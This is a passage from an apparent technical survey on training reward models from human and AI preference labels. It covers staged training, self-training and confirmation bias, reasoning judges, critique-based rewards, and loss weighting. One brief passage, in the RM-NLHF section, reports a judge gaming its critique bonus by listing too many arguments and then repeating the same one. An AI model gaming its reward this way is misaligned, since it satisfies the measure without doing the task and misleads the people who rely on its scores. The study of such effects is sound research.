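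Training on forum data first did not fully make up for having a smaller second set. On Arena votes, the 72-billion-parameter model scored 64.8 percent after training on HelpSteer2 alone, 66.7 percent after training on forum data and then HelpSteer2, and 68.1 percent after training on the 800,000 pairs alone. The forum stage closed a little over half of the gap between HelpSteer2 alone and the larger set, and the proportion was nearly the same for the 7-billion-parameter model.

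The reward models also chose better responses. In best-of-64 sampling with the smaller model and HelpSteer2, the forum stage raised the Arena-Hard score from 65.9 to 70.3. With the larger model, the score rose only from 88.5 to 89.7, perhaps because there was less room to improve. On AlpacaEval, a similar test, the length-corrected score of the larger model with 800,000 pairs fell from 57.0 to 55.6. The researchers also trained a policy by reinforcement learning, using reward models fine-tuned on Alibaba's own preference data. The forum stage raised the policy's Arena-Hard score from 91.1 to 93.1 and its score on an internal coding test from 56.6 to 64.5. Language models judged the responses on the public chat tests, so these scores do not establish that people would prefer them.

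### Does the recipe work with AI labels?

Forum votes come from people, who often know the subject. An LLM judge makes different mistakes, so the results with votes may not carry over to AI labels.

Cohere's two-stage recipe for *Command A* comes close to training on AI labels first and human labels last, but its second stage mixes human and model labels, so we can't attribute the finished model's quality to that order. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reverses the order, using human-verified labels to guide the AI labeling of 40 million pairs, 26 million of which were used for training.

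*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best controlled comparison with machine-made data, but its first stage uses heuristic labels based on which model wrote each response, not on judgments of quality. For each prompt, one language model writes two responses and a different model writes a third. The reward model sees one of the first two as a reference and learns to score the other above the third. The researchers generated 3.6 trillion tokens of such text with 184 models and model checkpoints, then fine-tuned the reward model on 150,000 prompts, each with three responses that company staff had ranked.

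To isolate the effect of the first stage, they also trained reward models on the human rankings alone, with the same reference format. These predicted preferences about as well but produced worse policies, so comparing preference accuracy alone would have missed most of the first stage's benefit. The policy trained with the full 7-billion-parameter reward model averaged 63.2 across 20 benchmarks, compared with 60.8 without the first stage and 56.5 before reinforcement learning. At 1.8 billion parameters, the first stage added 3.2 points.

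The gain required a lot of computing. Pretraining the larger reward model took 912 GPUs 175 hours, or about 160,000 GPU-hours, while training on human labels took about eight GPU-hours. *GRAM* (2025) also begins without preference labels, by training a model to write two responses to each prompt before it learns to choose between them.

These experiments support the general approach of training first on a large machine-made dataset. They do not test the case where an LLM judge chooses the preferred responses and the reward model learns the judge's preferences.

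### Why the order might matter

A reward model has to learn to recognize features of a response, such as whether it answers the question or contradicts itself, and how much weight to give each one. Learning to recognize features takes many varied examples, and cheap labels can supply them even when they reflect the wrong weights. Once the model recognizes the features, adjusting their weights takes far fewer labels. A few thousand human-labeled pairs may be enough to reduce the weight on length or increase the weight on accuracy.

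If this account is right, the human labels should come last because the final stage has the most influence on the weights. If millions of cheap labels came last, they would overwrite whatever the model had learned from people.

The results above are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. The first stage helps most when the second set is small, which is what we would expect if the model can't learn the features from a small set alone. Binary comparisons may transfer better because they leave a less rigid ranking to correct, which also fits. But Askell and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Dou and colleagues all compared two stages with the second stage alone, which measures the value of the extra data. To measure the effect of the order, a researcher would have to train on the same labels in sequence, in reverse, and shuffled together in a single run.

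### What the second stage erases

A final stage strong enough to change the weights can also destroy useful knowledge. On a test of chat answers with planted factual errors, the forum-trained model of Wang and colleagues scored about 90 percent before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it scored about the same as models that had never seen the forum pairs. On the three datasets, from smallest to largest, the 72-billion-parameter forum-trained model scored 82.2, 79.5 and 84.5 percent, and the models without forum training scored 81.0, 80.2 and 85.7 percent.

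A second test, with fluent answers that contain errors or miss the point, gave a different result. The forum stage's advantage was 6.6 points after fine-tuning on 7,000 pairs, but under one point after 100,000 and slightly negative after 800,000. A shorter second stage may have preserved more of this advantage. But the comparison models also learned more about these flaws from the larger datasets, so forgetting can't account for the whole decline.

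The subjects that the human labels leave out also matter. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance on harmlessness, and those trained mainly on harmlessness did much worse than chance on helpfulness. If a developer trains first on AI labels for harmlessness and last on human labels for helpfulness, the reward model could lose much of what it learned about harmlessness. Training on both subjects together avoided the problem, and larger models were less sensitive to the proportions of each.

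### What a short second stage leaves in place

The length example from the previous section shows how much work a correction takes. People choose the concise answer A 60 percent of the time, a score difference of 0.41, but the biased judge has taught the reward model a difference of −0.59. In a simplified version of training, each human label on such a pair changes the difference as follows:

new difference = old difference + step size × (1 if the label favors A, otherwise 0, minus the model's probability for A)

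The model initially gives A a probability of 0.36, so each label moves it toward A by an average of 0.60 − 0.36 = 0.24 times the step size. This push weakens as the model improves. With a step size of 0.01, it takes about 370 labels for the model to score A higher again and close to 1,000 to bring the score difference within 0.1 of people's. With a step size of 0.001, both numbers are ten times as large. If one in ten of 5,000 human labels concerns a pair like this, the 500 relevant labels are enough to restore the right order at the larger step size but not at the smaller one. Real training changes many features at once, so these numbers only illustrate the trade-off, which is that a low learning rate and early stopping preserve the model's biases along with its useful knowledge.

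Experiments confirm that biases can persist after further training. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models and LLM judges disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 percent of tests of features such as jargon and vagueness. They then fine-tuned reward models on pairs written to break the link between these features and the preferred response, but average disagreement fell by only 6.9 points. Fine-tuning on general human labels, without such pairs, would probably reduce it less.

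Some of a reward model's biases come from pretraining, before it is trained on any cheap labels. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) scored every token in each reward model's vocabulary as a possible response to a prompt, to find which ones it valued most and least. Reward models built on Meta's Llama differed systematically from those built on Google's Gemma, and the researchers traced the differences to the pretrained language models. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on both bases, using the same source and amount of preference data. A theorem discussed below, under weighting, also shows that fine-tuning may fail to remove a learned bias.

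More first-stage data can reduce a bias if enough of the labels go against it. Early in training, the forum-trained model of Wang and colleagues was right on 82 percent of pairs where voters preferred the longer answer and 57 percent of pairs where they preferred the shorter one. With more data, the first figure held steady while the second kept rising, because voters had chosen the shorter answer often enough for the model to learn exceptions to its preference for length. A judge that consistently favors length provides few such exceptions, so the correction has to come entirely from the human labels.

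### Choosing the settings

The three research teams made quite different choices.

| Study | Cheap stage | Final stage |
|---|---|---|
| Askell and colleagues | a tenth of the language-model learning rate; 512 pairs per batch; one pass | a hundredth of that rate; 32 pairs per batch; one pass, or four for moral judgments |
| Wang and colleagues | learning rate 0.000003; about 10,000 pairs per batch; one pass | 128 or 512 pairs per batch; at least two passes |
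| Dou and colleagues, 7B model | learning rate 0.0000167; batch size 4,343; one pass | learning rate 0.00002; batch size 320; one pass |

Bai and colleagues kept the tenfold reduction in learning rate between stages, while Dou and colleagues used a slightly higher rate for the human stage of their larger model. Their model had learned to tell writers apart in the first stage, so it had to learn about quality from the human labels, which may require larger changes. A model that already ranks responses roughly as people do after the first stage needs only a small correction.

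The cautious choice is to stop after one pass through the human labels. Bai and colleagues used a single pass in every stage to limit overfitting. Wang and colleagues trained for longer and kept the version with the lowest loss on held-out pairs from the same dataset. This detects memorization, but it can miss forgetting of what the model learned from the cheap labels, since the held-out pairs resemble the training pairs. Agreement with the cheap labels is a poor measure of forgetting because it should fall wherever those labels are wrong. Accuracy on pairs with known answers, such as those with planted errors, shows forgetting more clearly.

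Resetting the scoring head discards the first stage's weighting and keeps the features beneath it. This is attractive if the ranking learned from the cheap labels is badly wrong, as in the experiment with scrambled symbols. But the new head then has only a small set of human labels from which to learn everything, including what the cheap labels had right. A reset also doesn't remove a length feature from the layers below, so the new head can learn the same bias again if the human labels share it even slightly.

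Replay, which mixes cheap pairs into the final stage, limits forgetting but keeps reinforcing the bias in those pairs. In the length example, if a fifth of the labels come from the judge and the rest from people, training pulls the probability of A toward 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.36, or 55 percent, which preserves the right order. If half come from the judge, the target is 48 percent and the reward model learns to prefer the wrong answer. A developer can lower this risk by replaying only pairs on which the judge is known to be reliable. Askell and colleagues kept the language-modeling loss in the final stage, which penalizes the model for losing its knowledge of language without training it on the cheap labels again.

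When new human labels arrived each week, Bai and colleagues retrained their reward models from scratch instead of updating the latest one. This takes more computation, but it prevents the newest batch from having more influence merely because it came last.

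## Is the human set better spent on training the labeler?

A team can use its human labels to train the model that labels everything else, rather than saving them for last. Experiments show that a labeler trained on a small set of labels can recover most of the benefit of a much larger set. But many of the labels in those experiments did not come from people, and none of the studies below compares this order with training on human labels last.

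Training the labeler on the human set suits a team that has far more unlabeled pairs than it can pay people to label. If the team trains the labeler on 5,000 human labels and then uses it to label 500,000 pairs, the reward model learns from the human labels only through the labeler, unless the team also adds the human-labeled pairs to the reward model's training data.

### A reward model that labels its own data

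The simplest labeler is the reward model itself. In self-training, a developer trains the reward model on the labeled pairs, then has it assign labels, called pseudo-labels, to the unlabeled pairs. The developer keeps the pseudo-labels with the highest probabilities and trains the model again on those pairs and the original labeled ones.

He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, tried this on 700,000 pairs from eight public datasets after hiding most of the labels. Their reward model takes two responses and outputs A or B. They ran three rounds, keeping a pseudo-label only if the model gave it a probability of at least 0.8.

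| Accuracy on RewardBench | Labels used | Those labels alone | After self-training | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 175,000 (one quarter) | 52.4% | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43,750 (one sixteenth) | 68.8% | 84.2% | 86.2% |

Self-training closed 76 percent of the gap between training on the small label set and training on the full one for Gemma, and 88 percent for Llama. The eight datasets mix human labels with AI labels and forum votes, so the shares in the table are not shares of human labels. The experiment shows how much can be gained from a small sample of labels, whoever supplied them.

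The better reward model also produced a better policy. He et al. used Gemma to label pairs before and after self-training, and trained a small policy on each set of labels with DPO. GPT-4 graded the policies on MT-Bench, which scores chat quality out of 10. The untrained policy scored 1.4, the one trained on labels from before self-training scored 1.8, and the one trained on labels from after it scored 2.3. All three scores are poor, so they are weak evidence about stronger policies.

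A model learns nothing from training on its own predictions as soft labels. If it gives response A a probability of 0.85, the target is also 0.85, so there is nothing to correct. He and colleagues instead rounded each pseudo-label to a definite choice, which moves the target to 1 and pushes the model further toward A. This only makes the model more confident about that pair, but it can help the model judge other pairs. A model that reliably spots gross errors can label many pairs that contain them, and training on those pairs may teach it subtler signs of a bad answer. It can then label pairs it was too uncertain about before. The number of Gemma's pseudo-labels above the threshold rose from about 135,000 in the first round to 231,000 in the second and then leveled off, as did its accuracy.

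### When a confident label is wrong

The threshold keeps labels the reward model is confident in, whether or not they are correct. Suppose people prefer a concise answer 60 percent of the time, but a reward model trained on a few labels gives the longer answer a probability of 0.85. The pair passes the threshold with the wrong label, and the next round of training raises the probability further, an effect researchers call confirmation bias. No human label on that pair contradicts it. A stricter threshold would only delay the problem, because the model grows more confident in its error each round.

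Self-training may have preserved an early error in Gemma. One RewardBench category, Chat Hard, tends to reward the simpler of two answers. Gemma scored 50 percent on it before any training, 36 percent after training on the labeled quarter and 36 percent after three rounds of self-training. Training on all the labels gave 38 percent, so the bias against simpler answers probably came from the labels, and self-training preserved it. The larger Llama model rose from 41 percent after training on its labeled pairs to 59 percent after self-training, so self-training does not always preserve an early error.

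The problem is older than reward models for language. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, showed that image classifiers trained on their own predicted labels overfit their mistakes. The researchers reduced the effect by training on blends of two images and their labels, and including a minimum number of images with true labels in every batch. A team with preference data can easily copy the second remedy by putting some human-labeled pairs in every batch.

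A small human set makes confirmation bias more likely. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022), another study of image classifiers, found that the bias grew as labels became scarcer and that accurate pseudo-labels helped most early in training. Extra human labels therefore help more before the first round than after several. *Combating Confirmation Bias* (2023) lists other remedies, including giving uncertain labels less weight, adjusting the threshold during training and reinitializing the model each round.

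*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) used much stricter thresholds, 0.99 or 0.999, to train simulated robots from comparisons of their movements. With a few hundred comparisons, success on a manipulation task rose from about 50 percent to almost 100 percent. But the preferences came from a script that always followed the task's true reward. People's preferences between two chat responses are rarely so one-sided. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a probability of 0.99 requires a score difference of 4.6, compared with 1.4 for 0.8, so a threshold of 0.99 would discard most pairs in which both answers are reasonable.

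More recent methods try to make the pseudo-labels steadier. *ConsistRM* (2026) has a generative reward model judge each pair several times and combines the results with the average of its labels from earlier rounds. *DeDPO* (2026), which concerns image generators, derives labels from copies of the images with different amounts of noise, although it found that labels from the original images already worked well. Both approaches can filter out labels that change between attempts, but they can't detect a consistent bias. That takes information from outside the model, such as the small trusted set that *ABC-Align* (2026) uses to estimate the labeler's error.

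### Training an LLM judge on its own reasoning

A team can also use the human set to improve an LLM judge, which can compare responses before seeing any preference labels. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) did this with Llama 3.1 8B in *Generative Reward Models*. For each labeled pair, the judge reasoned in writing and chose a response several times. The researchers then sorted these reasoning traces by whether the choice matched the label.

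Training the judge to imitate only the traces that matched had almost no effect. Its accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset was 67.8 percent before training and 67.4 percent after. Accuracy rose to 73.9 percent when the researchers also used the failed traces, training the judge with DPO to make a matching trace more probable and a failed trace on the same pair less probable. One likely reason imitation alone didn't help is that a judge choosing between two responses is often right by luck, so many matching traces contain bad reasoning.

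They compared this judge with a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same labels, and with a judge trained to name the better response without reasoning first. They trained one set of models on UltraFeedback, which covers general instructions, and another on UltraInteract, which covers mathematics, code and logic. They then used RewardBench to test the models on unfamiliar data.

| Training data and test | Untrained judge | Judge trained on its reasoning | Judge trained without reasoning | Bradley–Terry |
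|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, held-out pairs | 67.8% | 73.9% | 73–74% | 73–74% |
| UltraFeedback, RewardBench | 77.8% | 81.9% | 78.9% | below 78.9% |
| UltraInteract, held-out pairs | 68.8% | 90.2% | – | about 94% |
| UltraInteract, RewardBench reasoning tasks | 76.6% | 87.2% | 70.8% | below 50% |

On familiar data, the Bradley–Terry model did as well as the reasoning judge or better. On unfamiliar reasoning tasks, it did worse than chance, while the reasoning judge beat its untrained version by more than ten points. On the other RewardBench categories, training on UltraInteract lowered the judge's score by three points, to 75 percent.

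The experiment shows how well each kind of model learns from the labels it gets, but not how well it learns from human labels, because language models labeled UltraFeedback and UltraInteract is not a set of human preferences either. Another limitation is that the judges that wrote out their reasoning took a majority vote over 32 attempts, so each verdict used far more compute than a single pass through a Bradley–Terry model. Voting raised the UltraFeedback judge's score by 1.6 points on held-out pairs and 3.8 on RewardBench.

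The source of the reasoning also mattered. In one variant, Mahan and colleagues gave a model the correct choice, had it write a justification, and then trained the judge to imitate these justifications. This judge matched the best one on held-out pairs but did worse than the untrained judge on RewardBench. They suspect that the justifications differed too much from what the judge would write itself. If so, training a judge to copy people's explanations may not work well either.

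### Learning from what people write

A preference label shows which response a person chose but not why. Two methods from 2026 therefore use written critiques in which annotators explain their choices.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, from Alibaba, first measured how often a judge picks the right response for poor reasons. On HelpSteer3 pairs where the judge chose correctly, its critique was flawed 26 percent of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A method that rewards only the correct choice also reinforces these flawed critiques.

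The Alibaba method, RM-NLHF, trains the judge by reinforcement learning and gives it a bonus when its critique makes the same main arguments as a human critique. GPT-5 mini compares the two. In a check on 49 hand-labeled examples, this comparison identified sound critiques correctly 86 percent of the time. Without the human critiques, GPT-5 mini was right only 49 percent of the time, so much of the accuracy came from having them as a reference.

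Of the 164,062 training pairs, 36,255 (22 percent) had human critiques. For the rest, the researchers trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict the bonus from the judge's critique alone. They kept updating MetaRM during training because the judge's critiques changed as the judge learned. In a smaller experiment, half the pairs had human critiques. Average accuracy with an 8-billion-parameter judge was 61.7 percent when the other half received no bonus, 62.7 percent with a MetaRM trained once at the start, and 63.6 percent with continual updates. The three methods ranked in the same order with a 7-billion-parameter judge.

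Removing the bonus from the main 7-billion-parameter judge, while keeping all its preference labels, lowered its average over seven benchmarks from 63.4 to 61.6 percent. The paper reports an average of 64.8 for the full version, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4, so the critiques added about 1.9 points, not 3.2. The bonus had a larger effect on policies trained with the judge. Four AI judges preferred the policy trained with the full version 52 percent of the time and the policy trained with the version lacking the bonus 39 percent of the time, and the rest were ties.

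The judge also learned to get the bonus without writing better critiques. When the researchers rewarded it for covering as many human arguments as possible, it wrote far too many arguments. Under a more balanced score, it eventually began repeating the same argument, so they had to add a check for repetition.

*EnGRICH* uses the human critiques to train a model that writes a short rubric for each pair. The rubric lists one to five specific points that a good critique should make. A second model, the verifier, checks the judge's critique and marks each point as covered, missing or incorrect:

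critique score = 2 × covered / (2 × covered + missing + 2 × incorrect)

If the judge covers three points, misses one and gets one wrong, the critique score is 6/9, or 0.67. The reward for a correct choice is 1 plus half the critique score, here 1.33, and a wrong choice gets no reward, regardless of the critique. If all eight of the judge's attempts on a pair are wrong, it gets one more attempt with the rubric and the verifier's marks but not the right answer.

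The 12,000 pairs with human critiques come from HelpSteer3. The other 48,000 have only a preference label, and not all of those labels are from AI, since they include 3,000 pairs from HelpSteer2, which people annotated, 4,000 derived from the human preference data in HH-RLHF, and 6,000 labeled using Reddit votes. People therefore labeled at least 25 percent of the pairs, and perhaps 32 percent. The experiment measures the value of adding critiques to this mixed set of labels, so it doesn't show how much human labels add to AI labels.

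Across seven benchmarks, *EnGRICH* averaged 69.2 percent with a 4-billion-parameter judge and 70.3 percent with a 12-billion-parameter one. Judges trained on the same 60,000 pairs with preference labels alone averaged 65.9 and 67.4 percent. RM-NLHF scored about the same as preference labels alone, at 66.3 and 67.2 percent, so RM-NLHF's advantage over them may depend on the model and data.

| Training of the 12-billion-parameter judge | Average accuracy |
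|---|---|
| Full method | 70.3% |
| No extra attempt after eight failures | 69.3% |
| No reward for the critique | 68.2% |
| Rubrics used only on the 12,000 pairs with human critiques | 67.4% |
| Rubric writer not updated after learning from human critiques | 66.7% |
| Preference labels only | 67.4% |

Using the rubrics only on the 12,000 pairs that people had critiqued gave no gain over preference labels alone. Almost all the benefit came from using a trained rubric-writing model to extend the critiques to the other 48,000 pairs. This is the strongest evidence here for spending human effort on the labeler. When the researchers stopped updating the rubric-writing model after its initial training on human critiques, the judge did slightly worse than with preference labels alone.

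A policy trained against the larger judge also benefited. Its score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows exact instructions, rose from 84.8 to 87.1, whereas training against the judge with preference labels alone lowered it to 83.7.

The same study also suggests that a critique can be worth several labels. The researchers used only the 12,000 critiqued pairs to test an existing method that rewards a judge for giving the same reasons as people. It averaged 65.9 percent with the smaller judge and 66.6 percent with the larger one, close to the results from five times as many pairs without critiques. However, the 12,000 pairs may also be better than the rest, since they come from a single carefully annotated dataset, and a written critique costs more than a choice between two responses. Training only to imitate the human critiques lowered the smaller judge's accuracy from 62.9 to 61.4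 percent, as the results of Mahan and colleagues would suggest, but raised the larger judge's by two points.

### When does a trained labeler pay off?

The self-training experiments by He and colleagues come closest to answering this, because they compare training on the labels alone with training on the same labels and then on pseudo-labels. Adding the pseudo-labels improved results by 10 points for Gemma and 15 for Llama. Some of that gain may come from the additional training rather than the pseudo-labels. Gemma was also barely better than chance before the pseudo-labels, despite having trained on 175,000 labels.

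The gain depends on the size of the labeled set. A first model trained on too few labels is too inaccurate to label well, a risk that He and colleagues acknowledge, but little remains to be gained once the set is too large. They gave Llama a sixteenth of the labels because a quarter would have brought it close to its limit. A team can check its own set by training on half of its human labels and then on all of them. If accuracy on held-out human labels is still rising quickly, a labeler could still help, provided that it is already right much more often than chance.

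A trained judge is most attractive when the reward model will have to score responses unlike the labeled ones, as it will once the policy changes. The reasoning judge of Mahan and colleagues beat the Bradley–Terry model on such responses. On responses similar to the labeled pairs, a Bradley–Terry model trained directly on the labels was at least as accurate in their tests and took much less compute to run. A team can use the judge itself as the reward model, or save compute by having it label a large pool once and training a Bradley–Terry model on those labels.

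Neither Mahan and colleagues nor the two critique studies tested that last step. The critique studies also do not include a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same data. The Alibaba researchers list public Bradley–Terry-style models, and one with 8 billion parameters averaged 68.7 percent, compared with 63.4 percent for their own 7-billion-parameter judge. But the two models had different training data and different base models, so the comparison does not show which use of the labels is better.

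A controlled comparison would start with one set of human labels and one large pool of unlabeled pairs. One reward model would train on the human labels alone. A second would train on the pool, labeled by a judge trained on the human labels. A third would train on labels from the same judge without that training, and then on the human labels, as in the previous section. A fourth could use a judge with human-labeled examples in its prompt instead of retraining the judge, as in *Skywork-Reward-V2*.

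A team that trains its judge on human labels must keep some of them out of training. The judge will agree unusually well with labels it has trained on, so those labels cannot measure its accuracy. If the team has 5,000 human labels and sets aside a random 400 for the audit described earlier, 4,600 remain for training, a loss of 8 percent. The audit will still miss any bias the judge has learned from the annotators.

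## How should the two sources be weighted in one training run?

A team can also train on both kinds of label at once instead of in separate stages, but it then has to decide how much weight to give each source. Weighting every label equally works badly when the AI labels are biased and far outnumber the human ones.

### Concatenation, repetition and loss weights

The simplest method is to put all the pairs into one dataset and shuffle them, which is called concatenation. With 1,000 human labels and 100,000 AI labels, a batch of 128 pairs contains about 1.3 human labels on average. Where the AI judge and the human labelers disagree about a type of pair, the reward model therefore learns the judge's preference. Lee and colleagues combined the two sources this way in the test described earlier. Raters who directly compared the resulting policy with one trained on human labels alone liked the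 two equally.

The team can increase the human share of the training data by repeating the human-labeled pairs, as *RLTHF* (2025) does. Ten copies of each of the 1,000 human pairs would make up 9 percent of the data. Multiplying the loss on each human pair by ten gives the same total weight, but it concentrates the effect in fewer, larger updates.

Both methods have less effect once the reward model has memorized the human pairs, because a label changes the model less as the model learns to predict it. When the model gives the opposite label a probability of 0.01, ten copies of the human label change the model less than one new label on a pair it rates as even.

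A clearer way to set the balance is to average the loss within each source first:

loss = (1 − w) × average loss on human labels + w × average loss on AI labels

Here w is the weight of the AI source. Concatenating the two sources sets w to the AI share of the labels, which is 0.99 in this example, but the team can choose another value.

### The best weight in the simplest case

Suppose the team wants to estimate a single number, the rate at which people prefer concise answers to padded ones. It has n human labels and N AI labels. The AI labels are off by b on average, and each label of either kind has variance v. If the team combines the two averages with weights 1 − w and w, the expected squared error is:

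error = (1 − w)² × v/n + w² × (v/N + b²)

The first term comes from chance variation in the human labels. The second comes from chance variation in the AI labels plus their squared bias. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight:

w = (v/n) / (v/n + v/N + b²)

With this weight, the squared error is (1 − w) × v/n. Human labels alone would give v/n, so adding the AI labels reduces the error by the fraction w.

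The table assumes 100,000 AI labels, a bias of 0.05 (5 percentage points), and v = 0.25, the variance of a label on an evenly matched pair. The typical error is the square root of the expected squared error.

| | 100 human labels | 1,000 human labels | 10,000 human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI weight | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| Typical error, human labels only | 5.0 points | 1.6 points | 0.5 points |
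| Typical error, concatenation | 5.0 points | 5.0 points | 4.5 points |
| Typical error, best weight | 3.5 points | 1.5 points | 0.5 points |

With 100 human labels, the best weight for the AI source is half, which halves the squared error compared with using human labels alone. With 1,000 human labels, the best weight is 9 percent, which cuts the squared error by 9 percent, whereas concatenating the two sources makes the error almost ten times as large as with human labels alone.

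In this example, the whole AI source is worth about 100 human labels. The first 1,000 AI labels alone are worth 91, so adding more helps little. Halving the bias would make the source worth about 400 human labels. At the best weight, each AI label counts about a thousandth as much as a human one. To get the same balance by repetition, the team would have to include every human pair about a thousand times.

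Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, derived the same formula for estimating many numbers at once. They also tested weighted mixtures on real data, though not on preferences. In one test, they classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, using Rotten Tomatoes reviews as the cheap source. Without weighting, adding cheap data could make results worse. With the best weight, results kept improving as they added data from either source.

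They found a nearly optimal weight by trying several values and comparing errors on held-out data from the scarce source. They also proposed a formula that predicts the error of any mixture from the results of training on each source separately. A team with preference data could train a few reward models with different values of w and keep the one that does best on held-out human labels.

### What the simplest case leaves out

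The calculation assumes that the team knows the judge's bias, and underestimating that bias does much more harm than overestimating it. With 1,000 human labels, the team can measure the bias only to within about 3 points. If the true bias is 5 points and the team estimates 2, it will give the AI source 38 percent of the weight, and the squared error will be 85 percent higher than with human labels alone. If the team estimates 8, it will give the AI source 4 percent of the weight, and the squared error will be 6 percent lower than with human labels alone.

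Jain and colleagues point out that the ideal weight always helps in their simplest model, even when the cheap source is unrelated to the target. But the ideal weight depends on the unknown bias. In that model, a weight chosen from the data is sure to help only if the team is estimating at least three numbers, a result related to Stein's paradox in statistics.

A reward model has to learn many preferences, and the judge's bias varies among them. The judge might be nearly perfect on arithmetic but 20 points off when one answer is much longer. A single weight for all the judge's labels would then be too low for arithmetic and too high for pairs that differ greatly in length. If the judge's biases cancel out on average, the formula favors concatenation, even though the judge may be badly wrong about each type of pair.

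The formula also minimizes squared error, but for ranking responses, bias matters most when it moves a preference probability across one half, which reverses the preferred response. The formula assumes that human labels are unbiased and ignores that a model can learn to recognize features of a response from AI labels. That benefit could justify giving the AI labels more weight than the formula does.

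Giving a biased source less weight limits its influence but doesn't correct its bias. *ABC-Align* and *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* try to remove the bias with debiased losses, which the next section covers.

### Learning one weight for each dataset

A team with several datasets can use a validation set to choose their weights. *DORM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with five datasets and a 12-billion-parameter reward model that predicts ratings instead of comparisons. It alternates between training the model on the weighted data and adjusting the weights to reduce the loss on the validation set.

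The method sets the starting weights by running each example through the model several times with different neurons switched off. If the scores vary, the prediction is uncertain, and the example gets more weight. If the average score is far from the label, the label may be wrong, and the example gets less weight. For efficiency, the method then assigns weights to whole datasets rather than individual examples.

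With 50,000 training examples and 10,000 validation examples, the reward model scored 91.5 percent on RewardBench. Ordinary training on all 60,000 examples gave 85.6 percent, so having the validation data does not by itself explain the gain. An epoch took 3.5 hours instead of 2.4. Reducing the validation set to 3,500 examples lowered the score to 90.2 percent.

| Dataset | Source of labels, as listed in *DORM* | Weight at start | Weight at end |
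|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Human | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Magpie | Synthetic | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| WildGuard | Adversarial safety examples | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| OpenAssistant2 | Human | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| OffsetBias | Human | 0.16 | 0.06 |

The synthetic dataset received almost as much weight as the best human one and far more than the other two, so human labels do not guarantee a high weight. However, the validation set contained equal numbers of examples from all five datasets, so the method did not tune the weights to human judgment alone. OffsetBias, which lost the most weight, was designed to counter common biases in judges. If the validation set shares those biases, the method could discard the data that would correct them.

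*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) does not need a trusted set. It adjusts a comparison's weight only if the model's ranking differs from the label, and otherwise leaves the weight at 1. With 10 to 30 percent of the labels flipped, the resulting policy beat one trained with ordinary DPO on clean labels. The method's guarantees cover a fixed fraction of flipped labels. They offer little protection against a consistent length bias, because the rankings of a model that has learned the bias will match the biased labels, which then keep their full weight.

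### Learning a weight for each pair

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* gives every training pair its own weight. This allows it to trust the judge on some pairs and ignore it on others. The method needs a small target set of trusted pairs and works as follows:

1. Give every training pair a weight of 1.
2. Train the reward model on the weighted pairs for part of a run, typically a tenth.
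3. Measure the loss on the target set, and calculate how it would have changed if each training pair had counted slightly more.
4. Raise the weights of pairs that reduce the target loss, and lower the weights of pairs that increase it, to zero if necessary.
5. Continue to the end of the run, then restart the model but keep the weights. Repeat for several runs.

The third step requires differentiating through the training process. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) made this practical for larger models in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*. *DataRater* (2025) also learned weights for training data to make training more efficient. In the preference study, looking only one training step ahead, as some earlier methods do, gave worse results.

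The experiment on mixed labels used the two samples described at the start: 45,000 pairs with votes from Arena's users and 110,000 different pairs with labels from Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers trained reward models with half a billion parameters, one on each sample and one on both together. The target set contained 3,000 Arena pairs with difficult, specialized prompts. The researchers used another 547 such pairs as the test set and 100 more to decide when to stop training.

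Without learned weights, training on the human labels alone gave the lowest test loss, and training on the Gemini labels alone gave the highest. The mixture's loss was in between, so adding 110,000 AI labels to the human ones made the reward model worse. With learned weights, the mixture gave the lowest loss of all, and the loss from the Gemini labels alone was much closer to the loss from the human labels alone.

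All the weighted runs used the same target set, so the experiment is good evidence that the AI labels added something to the human ones. It is weaker evidence that weighting is a good way to use human labels, because the unweighted runs did not include the 3,000 target pairs as extra training data. People labeled about 30 percent of all the pairs, counting those 3,000. The test set is also small, and the weights showed signs of overfitting to the target set.

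A separate experiment made the missing comparison, but with human votes instead of AI labels as the larger, less reliable source. The researchers combined 33,000 Arena votes with up to 6,796 more reliable pairs on science, mathematics and code, labeled by qualified annotators or automatic checks. They used the reliable pairs for training, used them to learn the weights, or split them between the two, with 250 pairs for the weights and the rest for training. Splitting them gave the lowest test loss at every size tried, down to a quarter of the reliable pairs. A few hundred pairs may therefore be enough to learn the weights if the remaining reliable pairs go into training.

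Learning the weights takes a lot of compute, but a team can learn them with a small model and reuse them for larger ones. Weights learned with the half-billion-parameter model also improved models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, which needed only one ordinary training pass. The tests at 3 and 7 billion parameters used human votes and science pairs, not the mixture with Gemini labels. The researchers also trained a simple formula that predicts a pair's weight from numerical representations of the prompt and the two responses. After training on about 45,000 Arena votes and some science pairs, the formula produced useful weights for all 155,577 votes.

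In one experiment with 77,000 human votes, the method took 58 GPU-hours and outperformed every alternative that used less compute. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, that is about $175. At the $0.67 per label that Lee and colleagues assumed, 3,000 human target labels would cost about $2,000, so the labels are likely to remain the larger expense.

Keeping only the highest-ranked pairs is riskier than weighting all of them. Selecting the top tenth of the Arena votes for the science target with TracIn, an older method, raised the share of pairs whose preferred response was the shorter one from 40 to 81 percent. The test loss was 1.74, worse than the 0.69 that guessing would give.

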